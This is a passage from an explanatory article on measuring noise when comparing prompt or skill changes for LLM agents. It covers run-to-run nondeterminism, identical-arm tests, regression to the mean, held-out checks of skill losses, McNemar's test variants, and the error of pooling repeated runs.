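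Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Runs can differ even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token and should in principle produce the same output every time. Bjarnason and colleagues found that temperature zero only delayed the first difference between runs, from token 5 to token 56 for DeepSWE-preview. The score's standard deviation was not lower at temperature zero for any of the six pairings of model and harness. *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests agents on web development, also used temperature zero throughout, and two identically configured sets of first attempts differed on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%).

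The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for instance, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a server processes requests from many users in batches, and the order of its additions depends on the batch. The model's scores for possible next tokens therefore differ slightly between batches, which can change the token chosen when the top two are almost tied. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) names batch size, which changes with the load on the server, as the most common source of this numerical noise. Hardware is another source, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points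 out that users often can't control it.

Setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise can also change the agent under test. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, so an evaluator who chose zero would be testing a much weaker agent than the one people use. Some models no longer offer the option. Claude 5 Sonnet, for example, ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

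A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers used to draw tokens, but it doesn't prevent rounding differences. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes outputs with a fixed seed as "(mostly) deterministic", and Microsoft's *reproducible output* says responses can vary even when the seed and the reported system configuration match. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's models diverged at only a few token positions. That consistency may be enough for a short answer, but an agent can write many thousands of tokens, and a single different token can change its later actions.

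Even with a perfectly repeatable model, the environment would still add noise. Wei and colleagues replayed 133 steps with models run on their own machines and got exactly the same output each time. In full reruns with one of these models, the outcome still changed on 6% of a small sample of tasks, because websites change, time passes and sessions expire. In *GUI-HARVEST*, the first image the agent saw differed between two clean resets of the same desktop a minute apart.

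Even if an evaluator removed all of this variation, so that every run of a given prompt was identical, chance would still affect the comparison, because an edit can push borderline tasks either way for reasons unrelated to its content. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from 150 tasks that each required a single model response and no interaction with an environment. At temperature zero, reruns were nearly identical. For the smallest of three models, only one task changed outcome in ten runs.

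Chen and colleagues then reworded the requests without changing their meaning, for example by removing extra spaces or adding neutral labels. The smallest model's pass rate stayed between 71% and 73%, but the reported standard deviations imply that 7 to 26 of every 750 matched runs changed outcome between two wordings. They conclude that wording causes 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. This greatly overstates the difference, because the ratios divide the spread of differences on single tasks by the spread of whole-benchmark scores, which averaging makes much smaller. Still, for this model, an outcome can flip after an edit for reasons unrelated to the edit's meaning, even when runs are repeatable.

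### Running and reading an identical-arms comparison

An evaluator can measure chance flips by running the baseline prompt in both arms, which software companies call an A/A test. Everything else should match the planned comparison, including the tasks, the number of runs per task, the harness version and how the environment resets. The timing should also match, because hosted models and websites change from day to day. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* put its repeated baseline runs in the same job queue as the candidates it tested.

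Suppose the 100-task example produces 8 repairs and 6 regressions when both arms use the same prompt. The total, 14, estimates how many tasks chance alone will flip, and its square root, 3.7, estimates the standard deviation of the net effect. If a new instruction then had a net effect of +3, that would be less than one standard deviation from zero, and chance alone could easily produce it.

The net effect of the identical arms, here +2, is a poor measure of the noise because it is a single draw that could easily have been zero. GPT-5 mini's two runs on *ComponentBench* had the same pass rate even though 48 tasks changed outcome. Wei and colleagues used the number of flips to estimate the noise in their web agents. Pass rates moved by 0.9 to 2.2 points between reruns, but they calculated that a difference has to reach about 3.8 to 4.2 points before a single rerun would be unlikely to produce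 it.

Repairs and regressions should also be roughly equal in number when both arms use the same prompt. A result such as 14 repairs and 1 regression would point to a cause other than chance, perhaps files left over from the first arm or a model update between the arms. Wei and colleagues note that changes to their test websites accumulated from run to run, so their threshold may be too low.

Some studies contain an identical-arms comparison by accident. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system in which several agents help diagnose rare diseases. The researchers removed, one at a time, agents that ran after the diagnoses had been ranked and so could not affect the ranking. The share of 624 patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first still changed by up to 2.4 percentage points. The paper notes that a reader could have taken the largest change as evidence that the explanation-writing agent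 was harming the diagnosis.

It is risky to estimate noise only from cases that happened to go unchanged. *SPRING-5* (2026), a study of edits to the tool documentation that agents read, first estimated noise using only the cases in which the documentation ended up unedited. That estimate suggested that noise depended strongly on the model, but it was unreliable where there were too few unedited cases. Deliberate reruns of the original text gave a sounder measure, and by the study's own criterion one in eight comparisons between identical texts counted as a win.

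Repeating the intervention arm also helps, since a new prompt can make an agent more or less consistent. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) notes that methods with more model calls have more chances to run into trouble. With flip rates within both arms, an evaluator can estimate how much the change affected individual tasks. In the notation above, the expected share of flips between the arms, minus the average of the two expected within-arm shares, equals the average of (q_i − p_i)² across tasks.

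*CRM-Agent-Bench* reports the figures needed for this calculation. It kept each agent the same and replaced the model that played the customer. For the agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, 13.5% of outcomes differed between the two customers, and 9.6% differed between reruns with either customer. The excess of 3.9 points corresponds to a typical change of about 20 points, up or down, in a task's pass rate, even though the agent's overall pass rate rose by only 2 points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 10.1% of outcomes differed between customers, and 9.5% and 8.4% differed between reruns with the same customer, so chance could account for nearly all of the differences between customers.

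This calculation is good at detecting large effects that cancel out across tasks, but it can miss a small improvement shared by many tasks. In the 100-task example, the helpful instruction has an expected net effect of three tasks but adds only 0.3 flips to the 14.7 that chance would produce. The calculation also doesn't identify which tasks changed; that requires running each task repeatedly.

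## Telling real regressions from chance ones

A regression in one pair of runs does not prove that the prompt change harmed the task, meaning that it lowered the task's pass probability. Harm can also occur without a regression. A task whose pass probability stays at 50% will regress in a quarter of paired runs, while a task whose pass probability drops from 90% to 50% will show no regression in 55% of them.

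### Estimating the effect on one task

To estimate a per-task effect, an evaluator runs the task k times in each arm and subtracts one pass rate from the other. The standard error of the difference is

√((p_i(1 − p_i) + q_i(1 − q_i)) / k)

For a task with pass probabilities near 50% in both arms, the standard error of the difference in pass rates is 41 percentage points with three runs per arm, 22 with ten and 7 with a hundred. A few repeats can therefore confirm that a change broke a task, but not that it made the task slightly harder. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a study of how agents recover from mid-task failures, similarly concludes that when recovery actions differ by 5 to 10 points, finding the best one would take hundreds or thousands of runs per action.

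Repeating only the tasks that regressed takes fewer runs than repeating them all. Suppose a new prompt has no effect on 30 tasks with a pass probability of 50%, but breaks four others, cutting their pass probability from 90% to 10%. A paired comparison with one run per prompt will show about 11 regressions, of which only three are real. The evaluator then runs each regressed task five more times with each prompt, and keeps the task on the list if it passes at least four times with the old prompt and at most once with the new one. On average, 2.7 real regressions and 0.3 chance ones remain. The evaluator must leave the original pair of runs out of these counts, because each task was selected for passing with the old prompt and failing with the new one in that pair.

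Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, used enough repeats to establish a real loss. They used SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tasks with expert-written skills. Models rewrote each skill thirty times in a row, with instructions to improve it but no information about how agents performed with it. GPT-5.6-Luna then ran every task at least 16 times with the original skill and with the final rewrite.

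The average pass rate fell from 39.9% to 26.7%, and the rewrites did worse in all 16 full runs of the benchmark. Fourteen tasks passed at least once with the original skill but never with the rewrite, and only two did the reverse. If rewriting made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. Some of the 14 could still be due to chance, since a task with a 10% probability of passing fails all 16 runs 19% of the time. The repeats are therefore strong evidence that the rewrites did harm overall, but weaker evidence about individual tasks.

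### Regression to the mean

Tasks chosen because they passed once tend to do worse when rerun, since some passed by luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, where "regression" does not mean a newly failed task. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who found that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves, and short parents have taller ones. It warns that without an equivalent comparison group, people can easily mistake regression to the mean for the effect of a programme.

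The 100-task example from the previous section shows how this happens with agents. In one run the agent passes about 55 tasks: the 40 it always passes, and 15 of the 30 it passes half the time. If it runs those 55 again with the same prompt, it will pass only 47.5 on average, or 86%. It will also pass an average of 7.5 of the 45 tasks it failed the first time, so the expected total stays at 55. In general, the expected share of passed tasks that pass again is Σp_i² / Σp_i.

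A developer who tries a useless new prompt only on the 45 failed tasks will therefore count seven or eight repairs. There will be no regressions, because a task that already failed can't regress. Testing only the passed tasks makes the same prompt look harmful, because those tasks can only show regressions.

The effect also appears when looking backwards in time. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, which discusses the problem in psychology experiments, notes that extreme scores in a replication were more moderate in the first run. If an engineer looks up the earlier results of the tasks that now fail, some will be passes. In the example, 17% would be passes even if the prompt had never changed.

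*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently agents repeat their recorded results. It used five runs of each task by each of five agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 command-line tasks, and treated the earliest run as the recorded result. In 68 of the 180 recorded passes (38%), the same agent failed the task at least once in its four later runs. A developer who had changed the prompt after the first run could have mistaken many of those failures for regressions.

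Among tasks whose results varied on a second benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, those that passed in the recorded run did worse on average in the repeats, and those that failed did better. Including only these tasks largely determines the direction of both averages, since a full pass can only get worse. The average change over all tasks is more informative, and it was close to zero for every agent, as expected if luck caused the movement in both directions.

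Even five runs may not be enough to identify which tasks are unstable. In one set of five runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's results varied on 25% of 87 tasks. In a second set, which covered 50 of the same tasks, they varied on 46%.

The usual remedy for regression to the mean is a comparison group selected in the same way. The skill-writing system by Moll, Corbeil and colleagues uses one for its limit on regressions. It compares the run with the edit to a fresh run with the current skills, and regression to the mean affects both equally.

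### The losses in SkillsBench

Skills raise pass rates on SkillsBench on average, but scores fell on some tasks, and several research groups have proposed removing or withholding skills because of such losses. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) examined how many of these losses are real. They reanalysed 8,769 public runs covering 83 tasks and 28 configurations (model and harness pairs). They grouped the runs into 1,531 cells, each containing all runs of one configuration on one task, with at most three runs per arm.

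The average score rose from 26.5% without skills to 44.1% with them, but scores fell in 206 cells. A cell's baseline score determines whether it can show a loss.

| Score without skills | Cells | Lower with skills | Same | Higher with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 921 | 0 | 519 | 402 |
| Between 0% and 100% | 400 | 135 | 69 | 196 |
| 100% | 210 | 71 | 139 | 0 |
| **All cells** | 1,531 | 206 | 727 | 598 |

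In the top row, the agent failed every run without skills, so its score could not fall. In the 100% row, the score could only stay the same or fall, and one failure in three runs with the skill counts as a loss of 33 points. Losses are therefore concentrated in the cells where the baseline did well, a pattern that regression to the mean would also produce.

Zhang and Long first tested each task by shuffling labels. Suppose an agent fails a task three times without a skill and passes it three times with the skill. If the skill does nothing, any three of the six runs were equally likely to be the ones labeled "with". There are 20 ways to choose three runs out of six. One gives the observed result and another gives its exact reverse, so chance alone would produce a difference this large 10% of the time. With three runs per arm, the results on a single task can't give stronger evidence than that.

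They therefore combined all the cells of a task. They shuffled the labels within each cell, recalculated the skill's average effect on the task, and repeated this 100,000 times to see how often chance produced an effect as large as the observed one. Because 83 tests will produce some false alarms, they set the threshold so that no more than about 10% of flagged tasks should be false discoveries.

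Thirty tasks passed this threshold, and all were gains. None of the 13 tasks with an average loss came close. The largest average loss was 13.3 points, on radar-vital-signs. Its score fell in five cells, rose in two and didn't change in eight, and chance would produce an effect at least this large about 21% of the time.

The skills may still have harmed some tasks. Zhang and Long estimate that three runs per arm can detect a loss on a task only if it exceeds roughly 24 to 30 points, so a skill could lower an agent's pass rate on a task by 15 points without being detected.

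The total number of losses could also easily stay below the number expected by chance even if a small group of skills were harmful. Scores were lower with skills in 206 cells, compared with about 368 expected under shuffled labels. But the many cells where skills clearly helped inflate the expected number, because shuffling turns large benefits into apparent losses. For example, the cell above with three failures and three passes becomes a loss in half of all shuffles.

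### Checking losses on held-out runs

In a second test, Zhang and Long looked for real harm more directly. In each of the 1,448 cells with at least two runs per arm, they randomly held out one run with the skill and one without. They used the remaining runs to pick cells of interest, then checked how those cells did in the held-out runs. They repeated the split 2,000 times and averaged the results.

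Cells with a baseline score of at least 80% lost an average of 20.8 points in the runs used to select them. On the held-out runs, they lost an average of 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 4.9 to a gain of 4.7. Regression to the mean therefore explains nearly all of the apparent harm to tasks that agents could already do.

Cells that Zhang and Long selected for showing a loss averaged −55.6 points in the selection runs but only −6.9 in the held-out runs (95% interval −12.9 to −0.7). Most of the apparent loss disappeared, but the interval excludes zero. Luck in the selection runs cannot carry over to the held-out runs, so if the skills had lowered no cell's pass probability, we would expect these cells to average zero or better there. At least some of the losses therefore seem to be real.

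The evidence is thin because the interval only just excludes zero. An outage could also explain the result if it disrupted several runs with the skill in the same cell, since that would lower both the selection score and the held-out score. Zhang and Long say they cannot separate such interference from harm done by the skill using their data. The average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A loss of 7 points in every selected cell would give about the same average as a loss of 70 points in one cell out of ten.

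### Rules for withholding a skill

If skills seem to do harm where the agent already does well, one could withhold them there. Zhang and Long tested four rules for deciding when to use a skill. The first loaded a skill only if the agent scored below 80% without it. The second and third used prediction models trained on the baseline score, the harness and features of the skill, one to maximise the expected gain and the other to avoid likely losses. The fourth picked whichever arm had the higher score.

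Each rule was scored in three ways. The first is a replay, in which the rule decides from the recorded runs and is scored on those same runs. The second repeats the replay after shuffling the labels within each cell, which removes any effect of the skills. In the third, the rule is scored on held-out runs. The table shows the gain in percentage points over always loading the skill.

| Rule | Replay | Replay with shuffled labels | Held-out runs |
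|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold if the baseline score is at least 80% | +2.7 | +3.5 | 0.0 |
| Prediction model, maximise gain | +2.8 | +6.1 | −0.1 |
| Prediction model, avoid losses | +1.7 | +5.5 | −0.9 |
| Pick the arm with the higher score | +5.5 | +9.5 | −1.7 |

The first three rules gained 1.7 to 2.8 points in replay but showed no significant gain on held-out runs, where their confidence intervals all ended below a gain of 1 point. They gained even more with shuffled labels, where there was no harm to avoid. The fourth rule did significantly worse than always loading the skill, because it dropped helpful skills after a few lucky or unlucky runs.

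Zhang and Long explain the false gain with a task that has a 70% pass probability with or without the skill. The agent passes all three baseline runs 34% of the time (0.7³). When that happens, the first rule withholds the skill and is scored on those same three runs, at 100%, although a new run would still pass only 70% of the time. The score is therefore 30 points too high in 34% of cases, which adds about 10 points to the rule's average score on this task.

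A cell with a baseline score of zero cannot have a loss. Among the other cells, one of the prediction models was barely better than guessing at predicting losses on tasks it had not seen in training. Given one cell with a loss and one without, it ranked the first as riskier 55% of the time. Across all cells, it did so 88% of the time, but just checking whether the baseline score was above zero achieves 85%.

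These results don't rule out selective use in general. The cutoff only approximates an earlier proposal for retiring skills, which measures the baseline on a separate set of tasks and so doesn't get credit for chance results. Wang, Zhou and colleagues' system for hiding skills similarly chose its skills using development tasks and was scored on different ones.

### Repairing a failure or just rerunning it

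Studies of repair methods usually start with tasks that an agent has failed, so regression to the mean makes the method look more effective than it is. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much rerunning achieves without any repair. It tested three multi-agent systems, in which several LLM agents divide a task and exchange messages. Each system attempted 200 web tasks, using the same model at temperature zero, and 536 of the 600 runs failed.

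Luan and colleagues then gave each failed task up to three new attempts, stopping at the first success. They did this with three prompts. One asked the system to solve the task from scratch after a failed or uncertain attempt. The self-reflection prompt added the failed answer and asked the system to consider what might be wrong with it. The critic prompt included the failed answer and fixed advice to check assumptions and evidence.

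| Method | Attempts | Tasks repaired, out of 536 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | up to 3 | 37 (6.9%) |
| Self-reflection | up to 3 | 23 (4.3%) |
| Critic | up to 3 | 20 (3.7%) |
| Instruction at the last step | 1 | 7 (1.3%) |
| Instruction at a random step | 1 | 20 (3.7%) |
| Instruction at a suspicious step | 1 | 108 (20.1%) |

Comparison with the plain reruns shows no sign that self-reflection helped, although a reader without those reruns might credit it with 23 repairs. The critic prompt repaired 13 tasks that the plain rerun did not, while the plain rerun repaired 30 that the critic prompt did not. Feedback may have made success less likely, although no difference within a single system was statistically significant.

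Successes were just as unreliable. Luan and colleagues took 54 successful runs and repeated each three times. The systems failed 85 of the 162 new attempts, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. If someone had added a new instruction before these reruns, the failures would have looked like regressions even if the instruction had no effect.

A rerun can pass without fixing the original problem. One task asked how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023. In every run, the pages the system extracted lacked the weather records. With self-reflection or the critic prompt, the system reported that it could not determine the answer. The plain rerun passed with an answer of 30%, which the system disclosed was based on general historical patterns.

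The last three rows of the table show a different approach, which replays part of the original run. Luan and colleagues recorded every model and tool response during that run, then restarted the system and fed the responses back to it until it reached a chosen step. There they added an instruction and let the system continue live. This keeps the history before the instruction fixed, so any difference must arise afterwards.

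In the most successful version, rules and an LLM judge detected signs of trouble, such as repeated actions or unresolved errors, and the instruction described them. This version repaired 108 tasks, nearly three times as many as plain reruns. It also used about 30% more model calls, but that is too few to explain the difference. Replay alone doesn't explain it either, because a generic instruction at a random step repaired only 20 tasks. The study cannot separate the benefit of choosing the right step from that of giving a more specific instruction.

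Because the method was tried only on failed runs, the study also couldn't measure how often it causes regressions. In normal use, the detector would sometimes interrupt runs that were on track to succeed. The 108 repairs are good evidence that targeted instructions can rescue failing runs, but the net effect of installing the detector is unknown.

### One baseline run for several variants

Developers often compare several versions of a prompt with the same baseline run. If the agent passes a task by luck in that run and then fails it with every version, the task appears as a regression in each comparison. Because these regressions all depend on the same lucky pass, they don't independently confirm each other.

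A task with a 50% pass probability can regress under all three of three new prompts by chance, even if none of them changes that probability. With a separate baseline run for each prompt, the chance of this is 1/64 (¼ × ¼ × ¼). With one shared baseline run it is 1/16, because only one baseline pass and three failures are needed. The 100-task example contains 30 such tasks, so with a shared baseline about two of them would regress under all three prompts by chance.

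In Tank and Nama's study, Sonnet 4.6 answered a customs-duty question (UID0096) correctly in the shared no-skill run but got it wrong in the same way with all three skill libraries. They argue that a chance flip would have appeared under one library but not the others.

The matching answers make it unlikely that the wrong figure was a random slip, but it could be the answer the agent usually gives, with or without skills. In that case, the baseline is the unusual run. One of the four runs passed and three failed. If the libraries had no effect, each run was equally likely to be the one that passed, so there was a one in four chance that it would be the baseline. The evidence looks even weaker because this example comes from a list of regressions, which only includes cases where the baseline passed.

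The overlap with the skill descriptions' wording is separate but fairly weak evidence, because skills written for questions about Treasury documents are likely to contain words such as "revised" and "customs" anyway.

The same doubt applies to a spreadsheet task that asked for "the number of the last day" in a range of dates. Without skills, the agent wrote 10, the day of the month, and passed. With each library, it wrote 45301, the number Excel uses internally for the full date. A description that mentions number formats may have caused this, but the wording is ambiguous enough that the agent might switch between the two readings on its own. Ten more runs without skills would largely settle either case. If the agent gave the correct answer nearly every time, the libraries would be the likely cause of the regression.

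Shared baselines also make totals less certain. A lucky baseline pass can add as many as three regressions to Tank and Nama's total, and an unlucky failure as many as three repairs. If all runs are equally noisy, comparing three variants with one shared baseline run per task, instead of three separate ones, doubles the variance of their average effect. Extra baseline runs are therefore worthwhile, because each one improves all three comparisons.

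### What repeated runs cannot reveal

Suppose an evaluator runs a task thousands of times and finds that a new instruction raises its pass probability from 50% to 60%. The evaluator still can't tell how many runs the instruction rescued, meaning runs that pass with it and would have failed without it. More repeats wouldn't help, because the evaluator never sees the same run with and without the instruction.

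The problem is the same as in Dawid and Senn's medical example, where the recovery rates did not determine how many patients the treatment harmed. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the tightest possible limits on the share of people harmed, and the same reasoning gives limits on the share of runs rescued. The share rescued is at least q − p (or zero, if q is smaller than p) and at most the smaller of 1 − p and q. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

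| If the instruction | Runs rescued | Runs spoiled | Pass either way | Fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never spoils a run | 10% | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| changes outcomes independently of what would have happened | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| changes as many outcomes as possible | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0% |

All three rows have the same pass rates, 50% without the instruction and 60% with it. Counting repairs in paired runs doesn't help distinguish them. Chance affects the two runs in a pair independently, so 30% of pairs will be repairs and 20% regressions whichever row is true. Fixing the random seed wouldn't help either, because the two prompts lead the agent to write different text and the runs soon diverge.

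However, repeats can narrow the range for a whole set of tasks. In the 100-task example, the helpful instruction raises the overall pass rate from 55% to 58%. From these two rates alone, the share of runs that the instruction spoils could be anywhere from 0% to 42%. Repeated runs would show that 70 of the tasks always pass or always fail in both arms, so the instruction can only have spoiled runs on the other 30. The pass probability on those 30 rises from 50% to 60%, so the instruction spoils at most 40% of their runs, or 12% of all runs. Kallus shows that the share is known exactly only when the outcome is certain in at least one arm. For instance, if an agent never passes a task without a skill, then the skill rescued every run that passes with it.

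## Testing whether the net difference exceeds chance

A prompt change has a net effect of +8 whether the agent gains 10 tasks and loses 2 or gains 40 and loses 32. The 10-to-2 split is fair evidence that the change helped, but chance alone often produces a split like 40 to 32. McNemar's test, published in 1947, measures how well chance could explain such results.

### McNemar's exact test

The test uses only the discordant pairs, in which the agent passed one run and failed the other, because tasks that end the same way in both arms add nothing to the net effect. If the prompt change does nothing, each discordant pair is equally likely to be a repair or a regression, like a fair coin toss. The test computes the probability that this many tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed counts.

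Ten repairs and two regressions make 12 tosses, which can come out in 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely ways. One of these has no regressions, 12 have one, and 66 have two, for a total of 79. Another 79 have two or fewer repairs. Chance would therefore produce a split this uneven, in one direction or the other, with probability 158/4,096 = 0.039. This probability is the p-value (unrelated to the pass probability p_i), and researchers conventionally call a result significant if it is below 0.05. In general, with n = b + c discordant pairs,

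p-value = 2 × (number of ways to get min(b, c) or fewer heads in n tosses) / 2ⁿ

with a maximum of 1. For 40 repairs and 32 regressions, the p-value is 0.41. The net effect is the same, but its standard deviation under chance is √12 = 3.5 tasks in one case and √72 = 8.5 in the other. With five or fewer discordant pairs, the result can't be significant, because even five repairs and no regressions have a p-value of 0.0625.

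The coin-toss argument is exact if the change doesn't alter any task's pass probability. If the change instead helps some tasks and harms others so that the effects cancel, the measured net effect on a fixed set of tasks varies less than coin tosses would. The test then gives fewer false alarms than intended.

### A confidence interval for the gain

A p-value doesn't show how large the gain is. For that, score each task +1 for a repair, −1 for a regression and 0 otherwise. The average score is the net effect as a share of tasks, and its standard error is

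SE = √(b + c − (c − b)²/N) / N

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. Sonnet 4.6 had 10 repairs and 2 regressions with Anthropic's skill library (N = 94). That is a gain of 8.5 percentage points with a standard error of 3.6 points, so the interval runs from 1.5 to 15.5 points. The library looks useful, but the gain could be very small or large.

An evaluator who treated the two pass rates as coming from separate tasks would get a standard error of 6.1 points and an interval that includes zero. With 40 repairs and 32 regressions in 200 tasks, the gain would be 4 points, with an interval from −4.3 to 12.3.

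### When versions of the test disagree

The calculation above is the exact version of McNemar's test. The asymptotic version divides the net effect by √(b + c) and looks up the result on the normal curve. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value.

| Repairs | Regressions | Exact | Mid-p | Asymptotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
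| 15 | 6 | 0.078 | 0.052 | 0.0495 |
| 40 | 32 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The middle row is a real result from Tank and Nama, for MiniMax-M2.7 on the document questions with the library their own tool wrote. Only the asymptotic version makes it significant. The confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 18.9 points and so excludes zero, although the paper's text states that the intervals of all its non-significant comparisons include zero. (The paper labels its intervals "Newcombe", but this one matches the simple formula above.)

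*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares the versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The exact version's false alarm rate averaged only 2.0%, so it misses more real effects than it needs to. The asymptotic version averaged 4.3% but exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, reaching at most 5.4%. Mid-p averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. Fagerland and colleagues therefore recommend mid-p and advise against ever reporting the exact version.

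That advice matters less for large test sets. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, simulated comparisons on 500 questions and found that the exact version typically detected a real difference 76% of the time, against 79% for the other two. But their p-values can still fall on opposite sides of the threshold. For two models that differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, Kotawala got a p-value of 0.049 from the asymptotic version and 0.054 from the exact one. An evaluator should choose a version before seeing the results and treat any result that depends on the choice as borderline.

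### Testing only for harm

The tests so far are two-sided, meaning they count uneven splits in either direction. Before shipping a prompt edit meant to save tokens, a developer may only want to know whether it makes the agent worse. A one-sided test counts only splits with at least as many regressions as observed. When regressions outnumber repairs, this halves the exact p-value and makes harm easier to detect. The developer has to choose the direction before seeing the result, because choosing it afterward doubles the false-alarm rate.

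In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) developed this test for models compressed to run faster. They compared each compressed model with the original on up to 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. Each question required only one response, so results flipped far less often than they do with agents.

| Version of Llama-3.1 8B | Regressions | Repairs | Change in accuracy | One-sided p-value |
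|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | 163 | 168 | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
| 8-bit numbers throughout (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and cache only (KV-FP8) | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |

The two compressed versions changed about the same number of outcomes, but only one was worse. This is evidence against an earlier proposal to reject a compressed model whenever it changes more than 5% of outcomes. A rule that allowed accuracy to fall by two points would have missed the damage.

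Kübler and colleagues combine the results from several benchmarks in three ways. The pooled test adds up the repairs and regressions across all benchmarks, and works best when the harm is spread across them. The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the strongest sign of harm and simulates how strong that sign would be by chance in the worst of six benchmarks. This makes it better at finding harm confined to one benchmark. Fisher's method combines the separate p-values and falls between the other two tests.

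They flag a model if any of the three tests is significant, which could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%. This weakens their main claim that the tests can confidently detect a drop of 0.3%. That drop, on a 70B model, has p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. Multiplying the smallest by three to correct for multiple tests gives 0.075, which is above 0.05.

A one-sided test shows whether regressions outnumber repairs by more than chance would explain. It can't show that no task got worse, because repairs can offset real regressions.

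### Repeated runs of the same tasks

Running each task several times reduces run-to-run noise, but counting every pair of runs as a separate task is a mistake. Suppose an agent always gives the same result on a given task with a given prompt, and a prompt change produces ten repairs and two regressions. If each task is run five times and every pair is counted separately, these become 50 repairs and 10 regressions, and the p-value falls from 0.039 to 0.0000002, although the repeats added no information. Kübler and colleagues warn against pooling repeats for this reason.

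The mistake is easy to make with existing tools. NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs* documents a command that applies McNemar's exact test and cites their paper for the method. The command pairs results by problem and repeat number, which treats repeats as separate problems. This makes no difference in the walkthrough, which uses one run per problem.

A less extreme example shows what goes wrong. An agent runs 20 tasks five times without a skill and five times with it.

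| Task | Passes without the skill | Passes with the skill | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | +100 points |
| B | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | +100 points |
| C | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | +80 points |
| D | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −40 points |
| E | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | −20 points |
| 15 others | all or none | same as without | 0 |

Pooling gives 14 repairs and 3 regressions in 100 pairs of runs, with a p-value of 0.013. The correct procedure is to average the runs within each task and arm, subtract, and analyse the resulting 20 differences. Their mean is 11 points. An evaluator can then use any of three methods:

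- A paired t-test divides the mean by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √20. Here that is 11/8.3 = 1.33, for a p-value of 0.20.
- A sign-flip test applies Zhang and Long's label shuffling to whole tasks. Swapping a task's two labels reverses the sign of its difference, and if the skill does nothing, either sign was equally likely. The five nonzero differences have 32 possible sign patterns. Eight of them give a mean at least 11 points from zero, so the p-value is 8/32 = 0.25.
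- A bootstrap draws 20 tasks at random from the 20, with replacement, and recalculates the mean. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the means form a confidence interval. All runs of a task stay together.

None of these is close to significant. The t-test is convenient with many tasks, but the sign-flip test is safer with few because it doesn't assume a normal distribution. When there are too many sign patterns to list, Kübler and colleagues draw 100,000 at random. With one run per arm, the sign-flip test is the same as McNemar's exact test.

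Pooling fails here because nearly all of the gain comes from three tasks. The main uncertainty is how common such tasks are, and rerunning the same 20 tasks doesn't reduce it. But if the developer cares only about these 20 tasks, this uncertainty doesn't matter, and pooling makes the result look less certain than it is.

| What the gain of 11 points is meant to describe | Standard error | 95% interval |
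|---|---|---|
| These 20 tasks only | 1.9 points | 7 to 15 |
| Neither (pooled pairs of runs) | 4.0 points | 3 to 19 |
| The wider population of similar tasks | 8.3 points | −6 to 28 |

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured errors of similar size in the scores of single models. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Pooled intervals were typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set.

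Correct averaging can still make a comparison much more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compares two training runs of a model on SWE-bench Verified. With one result per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive training checkpoints raised this to 3.5 and lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.0005.

### Tasks from the same repository or subject

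Results on different tasks can also be dependent. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 repositories. An AGENTS.md file applies to a whole repository, so if it misleads the agent on one task, it may also mislead it on others in that repository. Anyone who wants to know how such files work in other repositories therefore has 12 examples, each measured many times.

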